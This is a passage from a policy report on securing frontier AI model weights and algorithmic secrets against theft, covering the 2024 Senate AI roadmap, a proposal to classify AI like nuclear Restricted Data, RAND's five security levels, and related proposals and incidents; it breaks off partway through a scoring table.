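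Both are ways to enforce export controls. They would leave a thief with the stolen weights but short of hardware to run them. This defence is weaker than it sounds, because running one copy of a model takes far fewer chips than training it did. A spy agency could probably find enough chips for its own analysts and hackers. A shortage would be a bigger obstacle if the thief wanted to serve millions of users or train a better model.

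A third mechanism would protect a lab directly. The weights stay encrypted in storage and in memory, and the processor decrypts them only internally, for software the developer has approved. Someone who copied the disks or the memory would get unreadable data, but an attacker could still steal the keys, take over the approved software or bribe an employee who controls it.

All three mechanisms have practical problems that justify the senators' caution about feasibility. Anyone who has physical possession of a chip can try to extract its key, a design flaw could affect every chip of that type, and chips sold earlier may lack the feature. Still, the senators raised the idea in a passage on export controls, so a committee would naturally have started with the first two mechanisms, which do less for the labs' security.

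The research money in the funding chapter might have helped with the third. The senators wanted to fund "AI Grand Challenge" programmes, with secure and efficient software and hardware design among the topics, and they included security in a list of research priorities for trustworthy AI. An agency could have spent this money on better protection for model weights or on something else. The roadmap also supports defence spending on "secure and trustworthy algorithms for autonomy" in military equipment, which is about whether a weapon will behave as intended.

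### Government secrets, foreign partners and trade

Only one of the roadmap's security passages calls on named agencies to work with AI developers, and it concerns government secrets. The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group encouraged the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the Departments of Defense and Energy to help stop frontier models from "inadvertently leaking or reconstructing sensitive or classified information". A model can leak a secret by repeating something from its training data, or reconstruct one by combining public facts that are harmless separately, such as facts about a weapon's design.

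This comes closest to tampering, although "inadvertently" suggests an accident more than an attack. These agencies have long experience of guarding secrets from foreign spies, and regular contact with them might also have taught the labs something about doing the same. But the senators did not ask for that, even though they raised the possibility of classifying the most dangerous AI systems in a nearby passage.

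Elsewhere in the chapter, the roadmap calls for legislation "bolstering the use of AI in U.S. cyber capabilities". This is the most direct request for a law in the thirteen passages. Such a law would improve American cyberattacks and the defence of American networks, but AI labs would benefit only if someone decided to include them.

The passage on forced technology transfer concerns trade policy. A government can force a transfer by requiring a foreign company to hand over technology, or enter a joint venture with a local firm, as a condition of selling in its market. The company knows what it is giving up and can refuse by not selling there. American frontier labs have mostly stayed out of the Chinese market, so this pressure matters less to them than to makers of cars or industrial machinery.

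The roadmap mentions research security by name once. The term means keeping foreign governments from improperly obtaining research. The senators wanted legislation to create or join international AI research institutes with friendly countries, "giving due consideration to the potential threats to research security and intellectual property". They recognised that a new research partnership, like the extra labs Bengio had proposed, also gives spies another target.

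In December, Puglisi had made the broader request that all future funding programmes include security from the beginning. In the roadmap's funding chapter, the senators set a goal of at least $32 billion a year for non-defence AI innovation but attached no research security conditions to it.

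## The proposal to classify powerful AI systems like nuclear secrets

In the national security chapter of the roadmap, the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group encouraged committees to develop a framework for deciding when an AI system, "if acquired by an adversary", would pose "such a grave risk to national security" that the government should treat it as a classified secret. The group named the Energy Department's treatment of Restricted Data, the legal category for nuclear weapons information, as a possible model.

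The passage is one sentence long and sets no threshold, but its use of Restricted Data as a template is informative because that category isn't limited to information that the government owns, produces or controls. Ordinary classification, which rests on executive orders, generally is. In *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), the House Committee on Government Operations quoted the order then in force, which barred officials from classifying most private research unless the government acquired a proprietary interest in it. A president who tried to use ordinary classification to make a company's AI model secret would face the same problem.

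### How Restricted Data works

Congress created the Restricted Data category in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and kept it when it replaced that law in 1954. The category covers all data about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), or the use of that material to produce energy. The only exceptions are data the government has declassified or moved to another category.

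Information on these subjects is secret from the moment it exists, without any official classifying it. Quist, in *Security Classification of Information*, a history of the system, calls such information "born classified" and notes that the rule applies to private people and companies too. A physicist without a clearance could discover an atomic secret while working alone and have no right to possess it.

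In practice the Energy Department is more cautious with private work. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary can classify it, and they must do so in writing. The department must then publish a notice, which need not give details. According to Quist, the first such decision was made in June 2001, under an earlier version of the rule, and concerned a laser process for separating isotopes. Before that, officials mostly restricted private work by asking. In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the nuclear programme, asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb, and the magazine destroyed 3,000 printed copies. In the 1960s the commission asked four companies to stop their research on centrifuges for enriching uranium, and they did.

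To see Restricted Data, a person needs a security clearance and a work-related reason. A Q clearance can give access to all of it, and an L clearance only to the lowest level, Confidential. The material must stay in government-approved facilities. Since 1955, companies have been able to apply for permits to use some of it for civil purposes such as power reactors.

The penalties depend on intent. Under the U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data*, someone who shares the data intending to injure the United States or help a foreign nation can go to prison for life. The maximum is ten years if they only had reason to believe it would do so. Acquiring the data with the same intent can also bring a life sentence. The government can ask a court to block a disclosure.

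Officials can declassify Restricted Data if publishing it would not pose an "undue risk to the common defense and security". When they assess new information, they consider whether it is already widely known, whether it would help an adversary build weapons, and whether publication would benefit the public or the economy. They cannot classify it if there is significant doubt about the need to do so. The Code of Federal Regulations also forbids them from classifying information to restrain competition, which would matter a lot in AI, where a handful of labs compete.

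### A model that meets the test

Suppose Congress had copied these rules for AI, and a company then finished training a model that met the test.

The weights would be secret as soon as they met the definition, and the company would have to keep them on approved computers that only cleared staff could reach. But nobody would know exactly when that happened, because training changes a model gradually and testers find out what it can do only afterwards. The Energy Department deals with a similar gap by presuming that new information within the definition is Restricted Data until an official decides. Under the same approach, an AI lab would have to guard every very large model as a secret from some point during training until the test results came back. If Congress also copied the public notice for private information, foreign intelligence services could learn from it that the company had something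 worth stealing.

Clearances generally go only to US citizens, so many of the company's researchers would lose access to a model they had helped to build. Citizens would still have to wait for background checks. The company might set up a small cleared team and keep everyone else on weaker models. The Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, similarly limited staff to the information they needed for their own tasks. Quist reports that this caused a significant delay in at least one case and allegedly almost led to an accidental chain reaction at a uranium plant. An AI lab would run a similar risk if it denied access to the people who best understood a model's dangers.

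Many labs rent their computers from cloud providers, which would need government approval for their buildings and clearances for staff with access to the machines holding the weights. Amazon and Microsoft already run separate data centres for classified government work, but these are probably far too small to serve a popular model to the public. Labs would also have to remove any copies of the weights from foreign data centres.

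The effect on customers would depend on what Congress classified. Customers never receive the weights, so a narrow law could classify only the weights and let the company keep selling the model's answers. However, the Energy Department's definition of classified matter includes anything that "contains or reveals" classified information. Each answer reveals a little about the model, and a rival with enough answers can distil it. Under a strict reading of that definition, the company could sell only to the government and to firms with a permit.

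Papers that the company had already published would stay public, whatever their legal status. For future papers, Congress would have to decide whether the law covered methods as well as models. The senators wrote of an "AI system", which suggests they meant only the model. Congress faced a similar choice in 1946, when the first draft of the Atomic Energy Act would have restricted "related technical information" but not basic science. Legislators found the two too hard to separate and ended up controlling nearly everything. Today's nuclear rules presume that basic science, including mathematics and engineering, is unclassified. An AI version could likewise leave general machine learning open and protect the methods used to build a particular model.

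People with access to Restricted Data must not confirm or correct suspected secrets that appear in public. Under the proposal, a cleared researcher from the company therefore could not say at a conference whether a rival's published method works.

### What the nuclear rules would add

The strongest reason to copy the nuclear rules is that they bind private developers. The rest of the roadmap contains nothing stricter for a company with weak security than a standard that committees might support. Classification would require clearances and approved buildings, with criminal penalties for people who leaked the secret. Trade secret law, by contrast, mainly punishes thieves such as Ding.

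The senators were also right to start from what an adversary could do with the system. A rule based on a model's size or training cost would cover some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones.

Some historical evidence suggests that secrecy can slow a rival. In 1940, before any law required it, physicists in the United States withheld a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong, and turned to heavy water, which they could never obtain in sufficient quantity. Withholding the result may have delayed the German programme by years, although Quist says only that its course "might have been significantly different". Keeping an algorithm secret could slow a rival in the same way.

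Secrecy arguably protects more in AI than in nuclear weapons, because a country with a stolen bomb design still needs plutonium or enriched uranium, while a thief with stolen weights needs only enough chips to run them. But AI's lighter physical requirements also make secrecy harder to enforce. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, call the Atomic Energy Act a "ready precedent" for classifying AI research, but they point out that people can share such research and even begin developing AI on personal computers. They also conclude that no agency now has the power to classify it, so Congress would have to pass a law. Scher works at MIRI, the institute that Bourgon runs.

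### Free speech and the hydrogen bomb article

The courts have tested born-classified information against the First Amendment only once. In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article by Howard Morland explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had relied on public sources and interviews. The government argued that he had combined ideas that nobody had published together before and that the result was Restricted Data, though it did not argue that he had seen classified documents.

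Judge Robert Warren agreed that the article contained nonpublic concepts vital to the bomb, and issued a preliminary injunction against publication. Another newspaper then printed essentially the same information, and the government dropped the case, so no higher court ruled on it. The House Committee on Government Operations noted that Warren had arguably accepted the born-classified principle but had not expressly addressed it. The committee also noted that it was unclear whether Congress had ever meant the Act to stop publication.

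*The Progressive* is therefore weak support for an AI law. Courts presume that an order forbidding publication in advance is unconstitutional, and according to Mark and Scher, the government must show that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. That standard comes from the 1971 Pentagon Papers case, in which the government failed to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher thought in 2025 that the government would struggle to meet the standard for AI research without hard evidence of destruction, which it had for the bomb.

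They expect weights to get less First Amendment protection than research. Weights are instructions to a machine, and no one uses them to express ideas to other people. But people write, read and discuss training algorithms, so the First Amendment probably covers those. If this is right, the senators' narrower idea of classifying a system would be easier to defend in court than classifying the science behind it. In either case, the free-speech lawsuits would probably come from academics and from developers who publish their weights, since a lab that keeps its weights secret has little reason to sue for the right to publish them.

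### Money, staff and timing

A lab that had spent billions of dollars on a model would care more about the right to sell it. Permits for selected customers would help, as they did for nuclear power, but reactors had few buyers and chatbots have hundreds of millions of users. The government could compensate the company for lost sales, but its record of compensating inventors for secrecy is discouraging. Under a 1951 law, the government can order inventors to keep a patent application secret and owes them compensation for the damage. From 1945 to 1980, inventors filed 29 claims with the Defense Department, roughly one for every thousand secrecy orders, and ten were denied. The House Committee on Government Operations called the right to compensation "more illusory than real".

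The senators' roadmap aimed to make immigration easier for highly skilled scientists and engineers "in support of national security", and a citizenship rule at the leading labs would work against that. Defenders of classification can correctly reply that only a small group needs direct access to the weights, but some of that group are likely to be foreign nationals whom a lab could not easily replace. Foreign birth is also a poor guide to who will keep a secret. Leo Szilard, who led the campaign for secrecy among nuclear physicists, was a Hungarian émigré.

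The lack of an agreed threshold is a more basic problem. A physicist can usually tell whether a document concerns the design of an atomic weapon, but to apply the senators' test, officials would have to measure what a model can do and then predict what an adversary would do with it. The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group acknowledged that experts did not agree on when a system would count as artificial general intelligence, and suggested "proxy metrics" for abilities that tests could not measure directly. Testing one model at a time might also not be enough. Powerful AI systems now combine several models with other software (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), so a model could pass the tests on its own and become dangerous once connected to better tools.

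Officials could reply that they don't need to define general intelligence to classify a model that is very good at a specific task, such as designing biological weapons. The Energy Department already writes detailed guides to what is secret, and an AI guide could list specific tests and scores. But the guide would need constant revision. According to Mark and Scher, a significant federal rule can require two White House reviews of up to 90 days each and 30 to 60 days of public comment, so changing a threshold could take seven or eight months after officials drafted the change. Congress could shorten this process, and rules on military matters are exempt from the comment period.

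Secrets would also lose their value quickly. The Energy Department reviews its classification guides at least every five years. If Schmidt was right that open models were at most two years behind the frontier, a classified model could have openly available equivalents long before its first review. A shorter review period would fix this fairly easily, but the company would still have borne the full burden of classification for perhaps two years of protection.

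A spy might copy the weights before anyone tested the model, and classifying it afterwards wouldn't protect those copies. Restricted Data stays legally secret after a leak, which helps prosecutors but doesn't recover the data. The best response is to start protecting the model before training, based on the planned scale of the run, and relax the protection if the model turns out to be harmless. That seems sensible, but the capability test would then matter much less, because every lab attempting a frontier model would need the expensive defences.

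### The debate after the roadmap

Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI "Born Secret"?* that the Atomic Energy Act may already apply to some AI models. If a model can explain how to build a nuclear weapon, its answers could be Restricted Data even if it derived them entirely from public sources, as Morland did. Published weights could also be born secret, because outsiders can easily remove any filter. A developer that keeps its weights private can block the dangerous answers, so perhaps only the answers would be Restricted Data.

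This claim is narrower than the senators' proposal because it covers nuclear information and would not apply to a model whose main danger was hacking. Zhang and Henderson want the government to set clear thresholds and explain to developers how to test for them. But they doubt that secrecy is the right tool. In 1976 a Princeton undergraduate designed an atomic bomb on paper from public information. If anyone with a good AI model could do the same, they suggest, the government might do better to focus on later steps in building a bomb than on the information.

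No bill appears to have taken up the senators' idea of classifying AI systems. In July 2024 Senators Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski introduced a bill on AI at the Energy Department, but its stated purpose was to promote AI for the department's own missions, according to the U.S. Senate's *S. 4664* (2024). The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 came closer. It would have required developers of advanced AI to join an Energy Department testing programme and let the department demand their model weights, FedScoop reported. Developers could not have deployed a system until they complied, and the U.S. Senate text counted open-source release as deployment. The bill would have given the department that guards nuclear secrets a say over the most powerful models, but through testing rather than classification. It could also have left the government with a second copy of the weights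 to protect.

In 2026 the executive branch began to restrict access to some models without classifying them. Commerce Department officials applied limits resembling export controls to the most advanced models, including Anthropic's, and developers might need approval before foreign nationals could use them, according to Business Report's *US tightens control over frontier AI models due to security concerns*, which relayed a Bloomberg story that June. In August, Semafor reported that the White House was asking labs to submit their most powerful models for assessment 30 days before release, but did not plan to publish details of how it would assess their cybersecurity risks. Companies could still sell the models that passed.

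## Detailed proposals from outside Congress after the roadmap

On 30 May 2024, fifteen days after the senators' roadmap, RAND (2024) published *Securing AI Model Weights*, the final version of the interim study that Bourgon had cited to the senators. They had asked committees to support "physical and cyber security standards" without describing any. RAND described five levels of protection for weights, and for each one it specified the attacker it should stop and listed many measures.

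RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra to show how much a thief would save by taking weights. Running a model, by contrast, cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (fragments of words). RAND also thought weights were easier to guard than a model's design, because most people who use the weights at work never need to read or copy the whole file.

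### How RAND built its scale

Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND reviewed published evidence on hacking and espionage and interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen of the experts worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them in senior security jobs. The rest were government and industry security specialists, independent AI experts who had worked at leading labs, and two specialists in insider threats.

RAND researchers listed 38 attack vectors, techniques that bring an attacker closer to the weights, in nine categories. Four categories cover conventional hacking: running unauthorised code, misusing passwords and other credentials, breaking the access control system, and bypassing it. The other five are AI-specific attacks; eavesdropping and other ways into closed networks; physical entry; tampering with suppliers; and human intelligence, such as bribing an employee. RAND included distillation among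 the AI-specific attacks because it counted imitating a model as well as copying it.

For most of the 38 techniques, the researchers found a real case of use. They included a few others because experts thought them likely to appear soon, or because several experts testified that states had used them in secret.

They also defined five classes of attacker, from an amateur to a leading state's top-priority operation. Experts then rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how feasible it would be for each class to use each technique against an average technology company with basic security. Each rating refers to a single operation, so an attacker who keeps trying has better odds. If each attempt had a one-in-ten chance of success, ten independent attempts would succeed at least once about 65% of the time.

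These ratings helped decide which measures went into which level. If a technique scored 1 for the three weakest classes and 3 for the fourth, RAND would normally put the defence against it in level 4, the first level meant to stop anyone who could use it. Eight of the 38 techniques were out of reach for the three weakest classes but feasible for states, so a security team that had dealt only with criminals could easily overlook all eight.

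### The five security levels

RAND called the levels SL1 to SL5. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. The attack sizes in this table are rough guides. A later RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reused them unchanged.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the attack | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|---|
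| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multi-factor login, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for an easy target | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers and never on laptops, mandatory outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million, or an employee with access | An insider-threat programme, software that lets staff use the weights without copying them |
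| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, vetting of investors |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone who enters |

SL1 and SL2 mostly require labs to apply ordinary good practice thoroughly. SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND called one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A lab could therefore meet SL2 and still be exposed to an employee like Linwei Ding.

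At SL3, a lab must assume the attacker is already inside or knows of a flaw the lab doesn't. It needs two independent layers of security so that one failure doesn't expose the weights. SL4 requires four layers, and SL5 requires eight.

SL4 is the first level meant to stop foreign intelligence agencies. At the most critical points, a lab can no longer trust software or general-purpose hardware and has to build limits into specialised equipment. One example is a physical cap on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. This works because the weights are large. Two terabytes would take about 23 days to leave through a link that carried one megabyte a second, and guards might notice in that time.

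The same link could carry roughly 250,000 tokens of text a second, enough to answer about 5,000 customers at once. A popular chatbot would need many such links, and a thief who could use them all would finish much sooner. RAND's experts argued heatedly about this measure. Some thought it extremely useful and compatible with normal business, while others thought it ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use.

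At SL5, all weights except those serving customers stay on a network with no outside connection. RAND wanted protection equivalent to what the government requires for its most sensitive Top Secret intelligence. These measures would give a model much of the physical protection that the senators' classification idea implied, but a lab could adopt them without Congress classifying the model.

### Urgent measures and the role of government

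RAND singled out eight measures as urgent. It judged most of them feasible within about a year and reported that frontier developers had "not yet comprehensively implemented" them:

- a security plan aimed specifically at the theft of weights
- all copies of the weights on a small number of monitored systems
- fewer people with access
- stronger protection against copying in the software through which people use the models
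- insider-threat programmes
- several layers of defence
- tests by outsiders who imitate a realistic attacker
- confidential computing, which keeps the weights encrypted in memory while the model runs

Experts disagreed about part of this list. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless a lab cut the number of people authorised to access them to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. RAND suggested easing the conflict with better software, because researchers who can run experiments on a model but not copy it are much less of a risk.

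RAND said SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. The most advanced measures might take five years to develop and deploy, and RAND was unsure that anyone would begin without being asked. It recommended starting early on physical limits to data transfer, isolated networks for training and research, and special hardware that could run a model without exposing its weights.

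RAND limited its study to measures that companies could take themselves, so it did not work out what government should do. It also called its lists "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", and did not say which models needed which level. A committee could have used the scale to require, for example, SL3 for models that could help make biological weapons, but it would still have had to decide how to test whether a model fell into that group, who would inspect companies, and what the penalty would be.

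The levels also rest on expert judgement. RAND did not inspect any lab or check whether a company with every SL3 measure could keep out a criminal gang. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more as the attackers became stronger. The researchers warned that they might have underestimated the threat, because most advanced state operations never become public. The scale is therefore a reasonable guide to what a lab should try next, but reaching a given level is weak evidence that a lab is safe.

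Nevo addressed the government's role in a 2025 essay for policymakers. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposed a programme lasting two to three years, led by the White House, and assigned the work to particular agencies:

- The National Security Agency (NSA) would help to develop techniques for finding flaws in software and share them with AI companies.
- The cybersecurity agency CISA and the Pentagon's counterintelligence agency would develop a way of screening lab staff without slowing hiring too much.
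- The NSA, the CIA and the military's Cyber Command would attack important AI systems every quarter, using methods that commercial testers cannot, and require companies to fix serious weaknesses quickly.
- The Defense or Energy Department would build small, highly secure data centres to run models, followed by full-scale ones.

The government would own the full-scale centres and operate them with private partners, much as it does the Energy Department's national laboratories. The roadmap asked no agency to do nearly this much on lab security. Nevo thought each part of the plan would be useful without the others, so Congress could fund it in stages.

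### The Future of Life Institute's response

The Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark heads, responded to the roadmap with *Implementing the Senate AI Roadmap*, published on 17 June 2024. The institute's policy team praised the senators but worried that leaving so much to committees would delay legislation until it was too late, so it offered recommendations that committees could turn into bills.

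The senators had asked whether the country needed an ISAC for AI. The institute wanted Congress to create one and to require developers to give it documents about their decisions throughout a model's development and release. The centre would also designate models above a numerical threshold as a national security concern. Most ISACs run a voluntary exchange of warnings, but this one would monitor developers and have legal powers. The institute's example of a document was a model card, which describes how a developer trained and released a model, so the centre could learn a lot about dangerous models without learning how well a lab guarded them.

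The senators had asked when, "or if", export controls should apply to powerful AI. The institute supported the ENFORCE Act, which would give BIS clearer authority to control exports of certain AI systems. It wanted the bill amended so that openly publishing a model's weights would count as an export.

The institute went furthest on chips. The senators had asked whether on-chip security was feasible, and the institute replied that leading AI chips already contained the necessary parts, including modules that store secret keys. It wanted Congress to require secure chips for training models above set thresholds. The chips would have to support confidential computing, verify their location and allow emergency shutdown.

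This rule would have required every large developer to use confidential computing, one of the eight measures on RAND's urgent list. The institute was more optimistic about the technology than RAND, which judged that confidential computing was not yet ready for production use in mid-2024. The institute said the rule would not impose serious costs on chip companies. The emergency switch would need strong protection, since a saboteur who gained control of it could shut down a lab's computers.

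To protect weights outside the lab, the institute also proposed that auditors who need a model's full weights before an open release work in a Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility (SCIF), a room built to government standards for handling secret intelligence. This precaution matters most for models that fail the audit, since those that pass would soon be public.

Independent auditors would have to approve the safety and security of the most advanced models before release. The institute suggested 10<sup>25</sup> training operations as an example of a threshold, a tenth of the figure in President Biden's executive order.

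The institute's recommendations do not include the mandatory cybersecurity standards for AI developers that Tegmark had requested eight months earlier. The institute's liability proposal might have filled part of the gap by making developers of the most powerful models pay for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. If courts applied this rule to harm done with a stolen model, labs would have a strong financial reason to prevent theft.

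The institute also wanted legal protection for employees who report unsafe practices in AI development, which might have covered reports of poor security. By then, an OpenAI employee had complained to the board about the company's security.

### Aschenbrenner and the break-in at OpenAI

The employee was Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on controlling future AI systems and left OpenAI in the spring of 2024. On 4 June he published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay predicting that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, would probably arrive by about 2027. He expected AGI to decide the military competition between the United States and China.

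In *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argued that foreign intelligence services would eventually use their full strength against AI companies. He wrote that the companies compared their security with that of "random tech startups" when they should have used "key national defense projects", and that they could barely stop amateurs using ready-made hacking tools, let alone China's Ministry of State Security. In a chapter summary reprinted by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024), he accused them of practically handing the key secrets of AGI to the Chinese Communist Party.

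He conceded that the theft of GPT-4's weights would not matter much. The weights of later models would matter, he argued, so labs had a few years to prepare, though not many if AGI was coming in 2027. But labs were already developing the algorithmic secrets behind those models, and a spy who stole them now could help a rival build AGI later.

This is the best part of his argument because it doesn't depend on AGI arriving in 2027. It also concerns something RAND left out of its 2024 study. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival who stole two years of improvements, and would have discovered none of them independently, could train a comparable model with an eighth of the chips, so export controls on chips would achieve much less.

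A month after the essay, on 4 July 2024, *The New York Times* reported that a hacker had stolen this kind of information from OpenAI. The Star's reprint, *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), cites two people familiar with the incident. They said the hacker got into the company's internal messaging systems early in 2023 and took details from an online forum where employees discussed OpenAI's latest technologies, but did not reach the systems where the company builds and stores its models.

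OpenAI's executives told the staff and the board about the breach in April 2023. They did not tell the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI’s Internal AI Details Stolen in 2023 Breach, NYT Reports* (2024). Fortune (2024) reported that the company did not inform the FBI either, and that nobody thought the hacker was working for a foreign government. After the breach, Aschenbrenner sent the board a memo warning that OpenAI was not doing enough to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. OpenAI later fired him but said the memo was not the reason.

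The break-in supports Aschenbrenner's concern about secrets better than his claim about amateurs, because the reports don't describe the hacker's skill. Three months after telling its staff about the break-in, OpenAI made a promise to the White House about model weights, but that promise would not have covered a discussion forum. The press had not yet reported the break-in when the senators published the roadmap. The Future of Life Institute had pointed to a rule that requires publicly traded companies to disclose serious cyber incidents within four business days, but OpenAI was private.

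Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, argued that Aschenbrenner's forecast of AGI by 2027 rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. If Kannegieter was right, labs had longer to secure the weights that mattered, though their secrets were still exposed. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay from July 2024, objects to treating AI as a national security contest at all, arguing that this helps create the dangerous rivalry Aschenbrenner described. That is a serious objection to racing China but a weaker one to guarding the labs, since even someone who wants the two countries to cooperate has reason to keep powerful models away from criminals and terrorists.

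### Cost and slower research

Nevo estimated that state-grade security would require tens of billions of dollars for the full-scale data centres alone. Companies have two reasons to spend less on security than the public would want. They would suffer only part of the harm from a theft, and a lab that pays for strong security when others don't may fall behind its competitors. A rule for all American labs would largely solve the second problem, though it would not bind their foreign competitors.

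Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, suggested rewards instead. In *Security*, a talk about data centres and model weights, she proposed that government could offer cheaper power or exemptions from building regulations to companies that reach a certain security level (Thiergart, 2025). Labs badly want both, so this might work faster than a fine. Someone would still have to verify the level, and RAND had not designed its lists for that.

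Lost productivity may be a bigger obstacle than the money. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues drew on a workshop and follow-up interviews with 20 experts to set out what the strongest protection of algorithmic secrets would involve. Their study used a method similar to that of the 2024 study and lists 44 attack vectors, six of them specific to such secrets. The experts worried most about people. An employee can give away an important idea in a conversation at a party, and no limit on data transfer would prevent that.

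The main defence is therefore to divide up the knowledge so that few people know all of it. At the second of the study's five levels, this just means sharing sensitive research only with the teams that need it. At the fourth, staff would face strict rules on foreign travel, reviews of their publications, and checks when they leave secure rooms. At the fifth, they could not work remotely on the protected ideas and might have to live on site, and nobody could belong to two of the most sensitive projects. AI researchers often make progress by combining ideas from several projects, so the last rule could slow them considerably.

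Experts who supported such measures and those who stressed the costs mostly agreed that the costs were high and that strong security required the measures. They disagreed about whether protecting the secrets was worth the costs. More measurement can't fully settle that question, because the answer depends on how dangerous people expect the next models to be.

Thiergart, who wants labs to reach SL5, thought that the government's usual methods would suit AI companies badly. Nuclear-style secrecy would cause problems with foreign staff, clearances and separated projects, and few engineers want to move to a data centre in the desert.

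Nevo proposed developing the tools and facilities now but deploying them only if they become necessary. This would give the country the option of SL5 without slowing current research. The approach seems sensible for equipment that takes years to build, such as an isolated data centre. But someone would have to recognise when to start using the tools, despite commercial pressure to wait, and the tools would not help with secrets stolen before then.

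### Whether any company can resist a leading state

Some people doubt that a private company could ever keep out a determined major power. Some of RAND's experts thought no system could significantly hinder a top-priority state operation, while others thought SL3 measures would be enough against everyone. The historical record supports the pessimists, since American intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft are among RAND's examples of organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security. RAND defined SL5 cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority state operations.

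SL3 and SL4 are still worth pursuing even if the pessimists are right about SL5. RAND estimated that the most capable states can run more than 100 standard operations a year but only a handful of top-priority ones. To attack a lab at SL4, a state would have to use one of its top-priority operations, at a cost of up to $1 billion instead of $10 million, and it might decide that it had better targets. The lab would also be much safer from criminals, smaller states and its own employees, none of whom could mount such an operation.

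Labs also need to prevent sabotage. Thiergart argued that when AI systems do most of the work of AI research, progress could become so fast that a few weeks' delay might decide who leads. Each country would then have a strong incentive to damage the other's systems. Even a rival that had already caught up, and so would gain little by stealing a model, could gain a lot by secretly corrupting the training of the other country's models.

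### How secure the labs are

No public audit shows which level any leading lab has reached. In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that the most advanced might have begun some SL4 measures, and that others were still at a much lower level. Thiergart presented the estimate as a personal assessment and said that no lab had published this information.

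The estimate may be slightly generous, because Thiergart also said that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops, while RAND's SL2 requires labs to store them only on servers. Even so, the estimate suggests that Aschenbrenner exaggerated when he wrote a year earlier that labs could barely stop amateurs. Many of RAND's experts also understood in 2024 that companies had already adopted many of the measures at the lower levels.

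The labs publicly promised less security than Thiergart estimated they had in practice, and outsiders cannot hold a lab to more than it promises. Nevo found that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 protection for models that could substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. OpenAI had promised no specific security measures, even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

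SL5 remained out of reach in 2025, when Nevo wrote that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier AI systems and defend them against a top state's priority operations. The SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry, wanted American labs to have the option of SL5 within three years. It is developing a standard that covers cyber, physical, insider and supply chain security, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. Thiergart thought the work had started about three years late, and listed among the open questions whether a lab at SL5 could still serve customers.

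AI has since made the lower levels harder to maintain. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) found that the AI systems of April 2026 gave people without special expertise much more hacking ability than the language models of 2025 did. RAND had based its 2024 ratings on what each class of attacker could do at the time, and warned that this might change. An amateur with $1,000 can now probably attempt attacks that used to require a professional, so a lab that completed the 2024 list for SL2 may no longer be able to stop the attackers RAND designed it for.

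## How specific the recommendations were

A recommendation on lab security is specific if a committee can start drafting from it without first deciding what it is about. This can be tested by checking the recommendation for seven details: the asset to protect, the attacker, who must act, what they must do, a standard for measuring the result, a deadline or budget, and a means of enforcement.

The roadmap has four items that suit this test. The table below leaves out the House report, because Kudrin and colleagues summarised all its chapters without describing any recommendation to protect AI companies from theft. Its nearest passages concern open models, whose developers publish the weights, and the use of AI to defend the government against cyberattacks.

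President Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI on 24 October 2024, eight weeks before the House report. It gave officials 90 days to review whether the country's intelligence priorities covered foreign threats to American AI. The Director of National Intelligence had 180 days to list the critical points in the AI supply chain and the most likely ways for foreign actors to compromise them.

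In the table, 1 means yes, ½ means partly and 0 means no. The last column shows which of the two congressional documents came after each outside proposal.

| Item | Asset | Attacker | Who acts | Action | Standard | Deadline or budget | Enforcement | Total | Came before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roadmap: security standards | 0 | 0 | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 | ½ | 1½ | |
| Roadmap: ISAC | 0 | 0 | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | |
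| Roadmap: export controls | ½ | 0 | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 | ½ | 2 | |
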